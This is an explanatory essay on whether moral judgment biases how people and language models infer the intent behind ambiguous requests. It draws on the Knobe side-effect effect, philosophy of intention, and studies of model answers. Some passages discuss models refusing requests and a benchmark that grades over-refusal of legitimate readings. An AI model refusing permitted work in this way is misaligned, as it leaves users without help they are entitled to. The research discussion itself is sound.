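# Does moral evaluation shape how language models interpret what a request means?

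## What it means to interpret a request, and where morality might come in

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. Chatbots run on these models, as do AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking deliveries or writing software. People instruct these systems in ordinary language, which leaves things out, so a model has to interpret what the person wants before it can help, even if it never states its interpretation.

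Moral judgment might affect how a language model interprets a request. People more readily call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, a pattern known as the side-effect effect. Language models learn from what people write, so they might show the same pattern. But judging whether someone did something intentionally is a different task from working out what someone is asking for, and a model could show the pattern in one task without showing it in the other.

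Suppose a landlord writes to an AI assistant: "Help me get the tenant in 4B out by the end of the month." The landlord may want to offer the tenant money to leave under a lawful agreement, or may want to harass the tenant into leaving. The words fit both, so the request is ambiguous about its goal.

In the other request, a manager tells an AI agent to use the cheapest carrier for the firm's deliveries and adds that nothing else matters. In one version of the story, the cheapest carrier pollutes more than the firm's current one, and in the other it pollutes less. The manager knows this in both versions. The goal is clear, but the wording leaves unclear which side effects the manager accepts for the sake of a low price.

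People use "intention" and its relatives for several different things, and each raises its own question about the two requests.

| | The landlord | The manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting intentionally | If the tenant leaves in distress, did the landlord cause the distress intentionally? | Did the manager pollute, or cut pollution, intentionally? |
| Having an intention | What has the landlord settled on doing? | Has the manager settled on anything besides saving money? |
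| Having a motive | Is it spite, money or concern for the neighbours? | Is it duty to the firm or hope of a bonus? |
| Meaning something | What should the assistant understand by "get out"? | What should the agent understand by "nothing else matters"? |
| Further goal | What does the landlord want an empty flat for? | What will the firm do with the savings? |

### Intending, acting and meaning

Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives this as an apparent case of intention without action, though some philosophers hold that the reviewer is already, in a weak sense, on the way to writing it.

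Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, thought that a person can also do something intentionally without intending to do it. His example is a marathon runner who intentionally wears down a pair of sneakers, a family heirloom, knowing that the race will damage them and noticing the damage while running. The runner intends to reach the track by nine and works out how to get there, but doesn't work out how to wear down the shoes or adjust the run according to how worn the soles are.

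By that test the manager doesn't intend the pollution either. The manager isn't looking for ways to pollute, and would presumably keep the same carrier if it switched to electric vans at the same price. Whether the manager pollutes intentionally is harder to say, because the manager, unlike the runner, doesn't care. Bratman left open whether indifference matters here, and philosophers seem to disagree about a very similar case. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagined a man who pumps water into a house knowing that it will poison the people inside, and who says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains this as the sense that asks for the person's reasons, as opposed to evidence or a mere cause. The pumper's answer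 isn't one of the kinds she allowed, so by her test he does not seem to poison the household intentionally, although she also asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, holds that a paid pumper who carries on after learning about the poison does poison the inhabitants intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires the harm.

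A motive is the reason for which someone acts. Anscombe treated it as a wider notion than intention, since a motive such as revenge can lie wholly in the past, as in "I killed him because he killed my brother." Two landlords who both intend to have apartment 4B empty by the 31st can have different motives. One may want to punish the tenant for an old complaint, while the other is concerned about neighbours who can't sleep. People can also act intentionally without a motive. Anscombe accepted "for no particular reason" as an answer to the question "Why?", and someone who draws circles on a notepad during a phone call intends to finish the circle but has no particular motive for drawing it.

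According to Grice's *Meaning* (1957), to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce an effect in an audience by means of their recognition of that intention. Grice imagines wanting a very greedy man to leave his room. If Grice throws a pound note out of the window, he acts intentionally but doesn't mean anything by it, because his plan doesn't depend on the man's recognising what he wants. If Grice points to the door, he does mean something, because he is counting on the man to recognise what he wants and to leave partly for that reason. A person can also have a motive without meaning anything. Grice would not say that a vindictive examiner meant anything by a failing mark, even if the examiner wanted the candidate to suffer and wanted the candidate to know it.

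The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains that Grice later described more closely the effect a speaker intends when making a request. The speaker wants the hearer to form an intention to do the thing, partly because the hearer sees that the speaker wants it done. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argued that every intention on which meaning depends must also be out in the open. In a case adapted from his work, Alice sings raucously to get Bob to leave the room, but deceives him about the reasoning she wants him to follow in deciding to leave. Schiffer concluded that she doesn't mean that he should leave.

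Suppose the landlord asks for a polite letter about noise but secretly plans to use it in a campaign of harassment. Under Schiffer's condition, the harassment is not part of what the landlord means. A model that detects the plan learns something important about the landlord, but this does not correct its understanding of the words.

Grice reached a similar conclusion about purposes that nobody hides. If a speaker gives a man information to get him to do something, what the speaker wants him to do is irrelevant to what the speaker means. A landlord who wants 4B empty so that he can sell the building has a further goal of this kind, and the assistant can understand the request without knowing it. The landlord has this goal well before he sells anything, so the goal exists without the intentional act of selling. A clerk who types the message may not know about the sale, and the request then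 serves a goal that its writer doesn't intend to pursue. A landlord who acts purely from revenge may have no plans for the flat, and he would then have a motive without a further goal.

### How hearers get from words to meaning

Hearers can't observe a speaker's intention, so they have to infer it. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) argues that they do this by assuming the speaker is cooperating, which means that each remark suits the accepted purpose of the conversation at that point and is informative enough, true, relevant and clear. For example, a stranded driver says that the car is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver infers that the passer-by thinks the garage is open, or at least may be.

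The manager's "nothing else matters" calls for the same sort of reasoning. Taken literally it is false, since the manager surely cares whether the parcels arrive. An agent that assumes cooperation will look for a narrower claim that the manager could sensibly be making, perhaps that price decides among the carriers that can do the job. But assuming cooperation isn't enough to settle whether the manager meant to exclude pollution. A manager who knew the emissions figures and cared about them would probably have mentioned them, which suggests that pollution was meant to be excluded. However, a manager who assumed that the firm's environmental policy still applied wouldn't have thought to mention it.

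Grice also listed what hearers rely on: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, their background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share all of this. In his earlier paper, he wrote that hearers resolve ambiguity by asking which reading fits the speaker's obvious purpose. If a man at a fire calls for a "pump", they assume he doesn't want a bicycle pump. The list doesn't include whether a reading is morally good or bad. Morality could still affect interpretation indirectly, because background knowledge includes what people tend to want, and because Grice allowed that people also follow social and moral maxims in conversation, which can carry implications of their own.

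We can assume that a speaker is cooperative without assuming that they are decent. Grice noted that two people mending a car together share an immediate aim, even if each wants to drive off and leave the other stranded. Similarly, a landlord who wants to harass a tenant can be a cooperative speaker who is brief, truthful and relevant. So if a model favours the lawful reading of the landlord's message, that preference can't come from the assumption of cooperation alone. The model also needs evidence about what landlords usually want, or a tendency to favour morally good readings because they are good.

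### The question and the neutrality claim

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a prompt that defines an interpretation as a self-contained reformulation of a request, precise enough to allow an unambiguous answer. Under the same prompt, different interpretations should lead to meaningfully different answers. "Draft an offer to the tenant in 4B for an agreed departure" and "List ways to make 4B unbearable" would count as two interpretations of the landlord's message.

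Let P(r | w, e) be the probability that a model gives to reading r of a request, given words w and evidence e. The question is whether this probability changes when r becomes morally better or worse while w, e and everything else relevant to it stay the same.

Holding the evidence fixed is the hard part. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 95 of every 100 landlords who send such a message want the tenant to leave by agreement. The lawful reading is also the nicer one, but a model that gives it a probability of 0.95 is just following the frequencies. If the model gave 0.99 or 0.70 on the same evidence, something other than the frequencies would be affecting its estimate, possibly moral valence (whether an act or outcome is good, bad or neutral). A refusal wouldn't show that moral valence had changed the interpretation either. The model might give harassment a low probability and still refuse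 because harassment would do so much damage.

Tests designed for other purposes often don't isolate the effect of moral evaluation on interpretation. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies refusal by pairing a harmful instruction with a harmless one that has a different action and object but keeps the surrounding wording. This suits a study of refusal, but part of the wording changes along with the morality. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has a model state the literal content of a prompt, ask whether a harmful intent lies behind it, and then give the user's goal and a verdict of harmful or safe together, so one answer contains both the factual and the moral judgment. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) comes closer to the landlord example, using requests that have both a legitimate and a harmful reading. However, its graders score the reply, marking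 it as over-refusal if it withholds help with the legitimate reading, and that score doesn't show the probability the model assigned to each reading.

According to the neutrality claim, working out what someone intends is a factual task that does not, or need not, involve moral judgment. Experiments can count against the first version, which describes how people and models actually infer intent. The second version is only about how they could infer it, so finding bias in many models would not refute it.

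Bratman defended something close to the claim for one of the notions above, arguing that responsibility properly shapes which acts people call intentional, because one use of that label is to pick out what a person may have to answer for. We attribute intentions for a different purpose, to explain a person's planning and behaviour, and he wanted to keep responsibility out of those attributions. Otherwise we would say that the runner intends to ruin the sneakers, even though no such intention guides what the runner does. On this view, someone can accept that morality affects judgments about whether an act is intentional and still be neutral about whether it affects judgments about what a person intends. However, Bratman was writing about people's plans, not about what speakers mean. His argument also concerns how the two concepts should be used, so it doesn't show whether people or models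 keep them apart in practice.

### Training a model and looking inside it

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted to improve those predictions. A pretrained model, which has been through only this stage, continues text. Given the landlord's sentence, it might continue with the rest of the landlord's message or with a stranger's reply on a forum. Fine-tuning trains the model further on instructions and on human preferences between answers, and the resulting fine-tuned model behaves as an assistant. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach the model which requests to turn down. Comparing the pretrained and fine-tuned models can help locate the source of a moral asymmetry. If the pretrained model already has the asymmetry, it probably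 comes from human writing, but if only the fine-tuned model has it, it more likely comes from the later training.

A model's answers alone don't show how it computed them, so researchers also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a sentence. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from those numbers. For example, researchers might collect messages from landlords with hostile and with friendly motives, record the activations for each message, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe then sorts new messages correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with motive. But that information might be about something else, such as rude wording, and the model might not use it.

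Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations when it answers. Researchers choose a direction v, such as the average difference in activations between the hostile and the friendly messages, and add it while the model is running. This changes the activations h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model then rates the harassment reading of the landlord's request as more likely, the direction has some influence on its answers. A large α can also disrupt the model's other computations, so researchers need to check that the answers changed in the expected way and didn't just get worse.

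## Why people call harmful side effects intentional

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Bratman thought people sometimes do, as when a runner wears down his sneakers, while Alfred Mele held that calling a side effect intentional is always a mistake. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

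Knobe gave each person one of two stories at random. In the harm version, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, which harms the environment. The help version is the same, except that the program helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

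In both versions, the chairman knows about the side effect and wants only profit. Yet 82% of people who read the harm version said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the help version said he did not help it intentionally. Mele withdrew his claim in response to an early version of the paper.

Knobe then checked whether the result depended on how people think about companies and pollution. Another 42 people read about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking the hill. In one version, the order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it moves them out of the line of fire, and they escape. Of those who read about the deaths, 77% said the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. Of those who read about the escape, 70% said he did not intentionally take them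 out of it.

These answers are surprising if people first decide what someone did intentionally and then use that to decide how much blame the person deserves. Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more blame or praise also tended to call the effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise may explain why people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones, but the correlation doesn't establish whether people judge blame and praise before they judge intention.

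### How general the effect is

Knobe's result with the chairman story has replicated very well. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave a slightly shortened German version to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. In the harm version, 90.5% called the effect intentional, and in the help version, 92.5% said it wasn't. The share calling the effect intentional therefore differed by 83 percentage points between the versions, compared with 59 in Knobe's experiment. Most earlier studies of this story also found smaller gaps, though they relied on people who were easy to recruit.

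The size of the gap varied between groups, after the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics they had measured:

| Group | Comparison group | Difference in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation immigrants | Native Germans | 20 points smaller |
| People with children under nine | People without children at home | 13 points smaller |
| Members of a religious community | Non-members | 7 points smaller |
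| Women | Men | 5 points larger |
| Managers | Non-managers | 11 points larger |

The researchers had no firm hypotheses about these groups and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between women and men is especially weak. Second-generation immigrants answered much like native Germans, so the researchers suggested that newer arrivals may have different moral norms or know the language less well. Even in the group with the smallest predicted gap (religious men who were first-generation immigrants with young children), 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional.

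The evidence is much weaker outside the chairman story. In *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect*, Lau and Reisenzein (2016) ran four experiments with 565 German speakers. In one story, a minister of education approves a program that will improve universities but leave many applicants without a place. In another, a wartime sniper shoots an enemy officer, knowing that the muzzle flash will give away his position. Only 30% of readers said the minister had intentionally kept applicants out, and 33% said the sniper had intentionally revealed himself. When Lau and Reisenzein switched to the chairman, the figure rose to 76%. They later tried nine stories on the same people, and the chairman's harm was the only one that a majority (58%) called intentional.

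Those experiments contained no helpful side effects, so they can't show that the asymmetry was missing. If only 5% of readers had said that a minister intentionally created extra places, the gap between that and the 30% would still be sizeable. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave eight harmful and eight helpful stories to 416 Iranian university students and found the asymmetry in none of them. With 26 readers per story, the study would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the German one, but it could easily have missed a gap of 20 points. It also reports separate statistical tests for the harmful and helpful stories, which don't directly test the difference between them. Because both the stories and the population were new, it is hard to tell which explains the different result.

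So a large asymmetry is well established for the chairman, and it's much less clear how often people show one elsewhere.

Lau and Reisenzein also asked whether the harm was the character's intention. In the chairman story, 76% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 32% said that harming it was his intention. More than half of the people who called the harm intentional must have denied that he intended it. This fits Bratman's view that someone can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Both judgments also depended strongly on what the character was aiming at. When Lau and Reisenzein rewrote the nine stories so that the harm was a means to the character's goal or something he wanted anyway, the share who called it intentional rose from 32% to 81%, and the share who called it his intention rose from 18% to 76%.

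### Blame as a source of error

The psychologist Mark Alicke and the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer have argued that blame distorts people's judgment of whether the harm was intentional. On their account, readers want to blame the chairman. Because people normally deserve more blame for what they do intentionally, readers overstate how intentional the harm was, without noticing. They have no similar motive in the help version, because few people are eager to praise a man who doesn't care. Nadelhoffer worried that jurors could make the same mistake about a defendant who had done something terrible.

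The German data fit this explanation. Readers who called the harm intentional rated the chairman's blame at 5.3 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.7 among readers who didn't. However, we would see the same pattern if people blamed him more because they had judged the harm to be intentional.

Better evidence comes from people whose emotional reactions have changed. *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect* (Starita, Degni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 11 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports emotion and moral judgment. These patients and 23 healthy people read ten stories with harmful side effects and ten with helpful ones, and rated how intentional each effect was from 0 to 10. The healthy group rated harmful effects 8.69 on average and helpful ones 6.18. The patients'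 averages were 6.98 for harmful effects and 6.25 for helpful ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The patients recognised that the harmful outcomes were bad and found them about as morally unacceptable as the healthy group did. But while reading, they had fewer of the brief rises in skin conductance that accompany emotional arousal than the healthy group. This suggests that people need to react emotionally to a side effect, not just recognise it as bad, to call it intentional.

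I would put only moderate weight on this, because eleven patients are few and their ratings still leaned slightly in the usual direction.

An earlier study of patients with similar damage, which used two stories and yes-or-no answers, found that they called harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones, as people ordinarily do. In the study by Starita and colleagues, the healthy participants didn't report feeling more aroused by the harmful stories than by the helpful ones, so arousal alone can't explain why they judged intent differently in the two cases. Among the most serious stories, people who felt more aroused rated harms as more intentional and benefits as less so, but Starita and colleagues treated these correlations as exploratory.

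Intentionality judgments sometimes change when blame doesn't, which is a problem for the blame explanation. German managers had an unusually large gap in their intentionality judgments, yet they blamed the chairman about as much as everyone else did. People also call some costs intentional when nobody is to blame. In a story by the philosopher Edouard Machery, a customer wants the largest smoothie in the shop and doesn't care that it costs a dollar more. In an earlier study that Lau and Reisenzein cite, 95% of readers said the customer paid the extra dollar intentionally, though only 44% of readers of the German version did. Critics can reply that paying the dollar is the customer's means of getting the drink, which would make it a poor example of a side effect.

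### Blame as the message

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that the difference comes from what an answer implies in conversation. Saying that the chairman "didn't harm the environment intentionally" sounds like excusing him. Readers who think he deserves blame don't want to suggest that, so they say "intentionally" even if they don't believe it is literally true. In the help version they have no blame to convey, so they can answer literally. As Knobe noted in a reply, Adams and Steadman accepted that the two stories change how people use the word, but doubted that this reveals much about the concept behind it.

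If people say "intentionally" only to convey blame, they should stop once they can convey it in another way. Several attempts to show this failed. Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, thought those attempts hadn't let people condemn the chairman strongly enough. They asked readers of the harm version to rate the statement that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment, but did harm it knowingly, is morally responsible and should be blamed. These readers tended to agree, about as strongly as another group agreed with the plain statement that the chairman didn't intentionally help the environment.

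Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, pointed out that people might agree with the long statement because of its second half, without accepting the first. They ran three studies to check, all using the harm version:

- They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which combined "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with blame or no blame. All the ways of blaming the chairman were now available, yet 52% put "intentionally, and blameworthy" first and only 21% put "not intentionally, but blameworthy" first.
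- They asked 50 people to rate all four statements, and another 200 to rate just one each. Seeing the alternatives made no significant difference to the ratings. Of those who saw all four, 80% agreed that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame.
- They asked 54 people to rate a statement blaming the chairman, and only then a statement that he had harmed the environment intentionally. Most still agreed with the second statement, and nobody accepted the blame while denying that the harm was intentional.

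The last result is hard to reconcile with Adams and Steadman's explanation, because these readers had already expressed their blame. A defender could reply that if the readers then denied the harm was intentional, they would still sound as if they were taking back some of that blame. But if people feel pressure to call the harm intentional however much blame they have already expressed, it is difficult to test whether that pressure exists.

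In the second study, half of the people who saw all four statements agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he didn't harm it intentionally. Sytsma and colleagues suggest that "intentionally" may have a narrow sense, which requires wanting the effect or using it as a means, and a wide sense, which requires only knowing about the effect and being to blame for it. Lindauer and Southwood's statement uses "but" to contrast acting intentionally with acting knowingly, which may lead readers to adopt the narrow sense. If this is right, some of the dispute is about which sense readers have in mind.

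Habits of language could also affect which side effects people call intentional. *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026) examines a large collection of American English in which "intentionally" occurs 7,511 times. Most uses concern things like violence, deception and theft, and fewer than 10% are positive. Perhaps "intentionally harmed" sounds more natural than "intentionally helped", and if so, language models could learn the same habit from text. But the imbalance could also arise because people often deny that they meant to do harm and rarely deny that they meant to help, so the question of intention comes up more often for harm. Habits in the use of "intentionally" also wouldn't explain similar asymmetries that researchers have found with other words for attitudes.

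### Norms as a standard of comparison

Those other asymmetries are the main support for Knobe's later explanation, which he developed with Dean Pettit in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment* (2009) and then in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* (2010). On this view, moral norms are part of how the concept of intentional action works, so readers who call a harmful side effect intentional aren't making a mistake or sending a message.

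Pettit and Knobe thought that we judge attitudes by comparing them with a default. We do something similar when we call coffee at 20 degrees cold and beer at 20 degrees warm, because we compare each drink with the temperature it ought to have. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that attitudes run from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly in favour). The chairman is indifferent in both stories, so his attitude is 0. People are supposed to oppose harming the environment and favour helping it, so the default might be −5 for harm and +5 for help. If "intentionally" applies when someone's attitude is above the default, the chairman harms the environment intentionally, because 0 is above −5, but doesn't help it intentionally, because 0 is below +5.

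If this is how the concept works, people should be less willing to say "intentionally" when the chairman's attitude is closer to the default. A study that Lau and Reisenzein cite supports this. Fewer than half of its readers said that a character who felt terrible about increasing joblessness had done so intentionally. But Lau and Reisenzein also wrote their own versions of the harm story in which the chairman regretted the damage. Readers did see him as disapproving of it more, yet between 82% and 85% of them called the harm intentional, compared with 65% to 75% when he didn't care. Each version had only about twenty readers and the difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right.

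The default in a new story is also unclear. Readers thought it quite bad that the minister kept applicants out of university, but most still said he hadn't done so intentionally. Pettit and Knobe could say the default is closer to neutral in that case, but this kind of explanation could fit almost any result unless someone measures the default separately.

### The cost of missing harm

Another explanation comes from error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, it can be better to make the less harmful one more often, as smoke alarms do when they sound without a fire. The psychologist Cory Clark applied this idea to blame. Failing to blame someone whom blame would have deterred may harm a group more than blaming someone whom it couldn't have deterred. People would then do well to assume more readily that someone is responsible when there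 is harm.

Let p be the probability that someone acted intentionally, M how bad it is to miss an intentional act, and F how bad it is to wrongly call an act intentional. Calling the act intentional is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing intentional harm is nine times as bad as wrongly assuming it, the threshold falls to 0.1. A judge who uses the 0.1 threshold for the harm story and the 0.5 threshold for the help story would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional, even with the same probability of 0.3 in both.

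The same formula implies that worse harm should lower the threshold further. Oda (2023) tested this with the lieutenant story on 258 Japanese adults. In the three harm versions, the order sends ten soldiers into the line of fire, and none, five or all of them die. In the help version, the order takes them out of danger. On a scale from 0 to 8, the median intentionality rating was 5 for the help version, 7 for the harm version in which nobody died, and 8 for the two in which five or ten soldiers died. Intentionality ratings didn't differ significantly among the three harm versions, although blame was higher when soldiers died than when they all survived.

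This counts somewhat against the cost explanation, and against the idea that intentionality judgments simply follow blame. But almost half of the readers chose the highest rating even when nobody died, so the ratings had little room to rise. Oda also noted that judging someone's intentions may be useful mainly for predicting what they will do next. In that case, the harm they might cause in the future would matter more than the number of people they have already killed.

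### Norm-breaking as evidence

In Oda's experiment, readers rated the harm version higher than the help version even when all the soldiers survived in both. The two versions differed in what the lieutenant expected to happen. This fits an explanation by Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo (2010), who argued that we can infer something about a person's state of mind when they break a norm.

Most people have reasons not to harm the environment, such as their conscience or their reputation. A chairman who goes ahead with a harmful plan shows that these reasons don't stop him. Going ahead with a plan that happens to help the environment shows much less, since people would be happy to do that whether or not they cared about the environment. So the two chairmen seem to have different states of mind, even though they use almost the same words, and readers could be sensibly inferring this from what each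 is prepared to do.

The difficulty is that the chairman says he doesn't care at all, which seems to leave little to infer from his decision, yet the asymmetry is very large. One possible reply is that readers hear his two remarks differently. "I don't care at all about harming the environment" can sound like a willingness to do damage, while "I don't care at all about helping the environment" sounds more like indifference.

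### What the explanations predict for the carrier instruction

None of these experiments asked people what an instruction meant, so their results don't apply directly to requests, but the explanations do make different predictions. In the earlier example, a manager tells an AI agent to use the cheapest carrier and adds that nothing else matters. The manager knows whether that carrier pollutes more or less than the current one, and the agent hasn't booked anything yet.

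Suppose the agent is considering two readings of the request. On the price-only reading, emissions should not affect the choice. On the policy reading, the firm's environmental policy still applies, and the agent should choose the cheapest carrier that complies with it. The table shows whether the price-only reading should become more probable when the cheapest carrier is dirtier instead of cleaner.

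| Explanation | Is the price-only reading more probable for the dirtier carrier? |
| --- | --- |
| Blame distorts judgment | Yes, if expected pollution is enough to provoke blame |
| People say "intentionally" to convey blame | No |
| "Intentionally" sounds natural with bad acts | No |
| Norms set the default for "intentionally" | No, unless they also affect how the agent describes the manager's attitude |
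| Missing harm is costly | Not necessarily, but the agent may act differently |
| Breaking a norm is evidence | Yes |

The blame explanation depends on there being someone to blame, and there is no pollution before the agent books a carrier. But the expectation of harm may be enough, since Oda's readers blamed the lieutenant heavily even when every soldier survived. An agent that reacted in the same way would exaggerate the manager's indifference and favour the price-only reading. If blame arises only after harm occurs, the agent should interpret the instruction the same way in both versions.

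Adams and Steadman's explanation gives no reason to expect a difference. An agent choosing a carrier isn't telling anyone what it thinks of the manager, so it doesn't risk seeming to excuse the manager. That risk would arise if someone later asked the agent whether the manager had polluted intentionally. The associations of the word "intentionally" also shouldn't matter to an agent that doesn't need to use it.

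On Pettit and Knobe's account, the manager's attitude is the same in both versions, and only the default changes. How the agent should interpret the instruction depends on whether the manager would object to the emissions, and that depends on the manager's attitude, not on the default. But Pettit and Knobe also suspected that moral judgment affects every ordinary concept we use to describe attitudes. If the agent interprets the instruction by judging whether the manager is "willing" to raise or cut emissions, it might apply a different standard to each, and its interpretation could then change.

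Under the cost explanation, it matters who is making the mistake. Someone who wants to guard against a careless manager has reason to suspect indifference too readily. The agent instead risks polluting against the manager's wishes. Let H be how bad that mistake is, and S how bad it is to give up the saving needlessly. Booking the cheapest carrier is the better choice only if the price-only reading has a probability above H/(H + S). Suppose the agent gives that reading a probability of 0.75. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the agent should book. If polluting by mistake is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9 and the agent should choose a compliant carrier or ask, even though its interpretation hasn't changed.

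Uttich and Lombrozo's explanation predicts a change in interpretation. Suppose that half of all managers are indifferent to emissions and intend the price-only reading, while the other half care and intend the policy reading. Indifferent managers say "nothing else matters" 90% of the time, whether the cheapest carrier is cleaner or dirtier. Managers who care say it 90% of the time when the cheapest carrier is cleaner, but only 30% of the time when it is dirtier, because they would usually mention the policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the price-only reading is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 when the cheapest carrier is dirtier and 0.45/(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5 when it is cleaner. This difference comes from information about how managers talk and doesn't require the agent to condemn anyone, so it wouldn't be an effect of moral valence with the evidence held fixed.

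Comparing the dirty carrier with a slow one could help separate these possibilities. Delay is a drawback for the firm, but choosing a slow carrier isn't usually wrong. If managers who care about speed mention it as reliably as managers who care about emissions mention emissions, their silence is equally strong evidence in both cases. An agent that relies only on this evidence should then favour the price-only reading equally for both carriers, while an agent influenced by blame should favour it more for the dirty one.

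## Whether language models show the same asymmetry

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues gave Knobe's chairman story to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat, which were leading models at the time. All four called the harm intentional more often than the help. These models are now old, but few later tests report how individual models answer this story.

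The researchers collected 100 responses from each model. In a standing instruction, they told the model that it was an AI reacting to stories on psychological scales and should reply only with numbers. The model first rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, then answered yes or no to whether he had acted intentionally.

GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional and never the help. Llama 2 showed the same tendency less strongly, scoring 0.39 on a scale from 0 (the version of the story makes no difference to the answer) to 1 (the version fully determines the answer).

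The blame ratings don't explain these differences. Claude 2.1's blame and praise ratings differed least, yet its answers about intention split perfectly. Llama 2 gave more blame and more praise than people do, but showed the weakest asymmetry. If blame drove the answers about intention, we would expect a pattern closer to the opposite. But this compares only four models, and the blame question came first, so it may have influenced later answers.

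### Answers that never vary

People disagree about whether the chairman caused the harm intentionally. In the large German sample, 90.5% said he did, so the chance that fifty randomly chosen Germans would all say so is about 0.7%. Three of the four models never gave the minority answer, even though Almeida and colleagues had set GPT-4's temperature (which adds randomness to a model's choice of words) above its default to get more variety. Researchers studying GPT-3 had earlier called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered contested questions about as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. A model that answers this uniformly can be a poor substitute for a population even when it matches the majority.

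This doesn't mean the models have a stronger asymmetry than people. Sampling one model a hundred times is more like asking one person the same question a hundred times than asking a hundred people, and most people would probably give the same answer each time. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close the decision was.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers a way to think about this. Huang tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty moral dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. Graded ratings gave each model's stance θ on a dilemma, from −1 to 1. Huang then modelled the yes-or-no answers with an equation that, for a question where "yes" expresses support, amounts to

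P(yes) = σ((θ + m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here m is a bias towards answering "yes" regardless of the dilemma, and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. When s is small, even a slight leaning produces a near-certain answer. The fitted values of s varied widely across models, from 0.03 to 0.95.

Suppose answers about intention work the same way, and a model leans slightly towards calling the chairman's harm intentional (θ = 0.1) and slightly against calling the help intentional (θ = −0.1). These leanings and the values of m below are made up.

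| Pull towards "yes" (m) | Gradualness (s) | "Yes" to harm | "Yes" to help | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 | 97% | 3% | 93 points |
| 0 | 0.95 | 53% | 47% | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

The underlying difference between harm and help is the same in every row, so the contrast between Llama 2 and the other three models could come from how they tend to answer yes-or-no questions rather than how they judge the chairman.

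These habits can be strong. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, the affirmative verdict always comes with the word "yes" in the same position. Huang separated the verdict, word and position by asking whether the model approved or opposed, swapping the order of the answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, strongly favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no preference for either word, but it favoured the affirmative verdict under every set of labels.

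A constant pull towards "yes" would affect the harm and help versions alike, so it couldn't create an asymmetry, but it could easily hide one. Huang got more consistent results by letting models state a decision in their own words and having another model classify it. These decisions agreed well with the graded ratings (median correlation 0.87), which suggests that free answers or ratings would also be a better way to ask about the chairman.

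### The same models before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) compared ratings from pretrained models with ratings from fine-tuned versions of the same models. They used 80 short scenarios from earlier research on people, half with bad side effects and half with good ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths.

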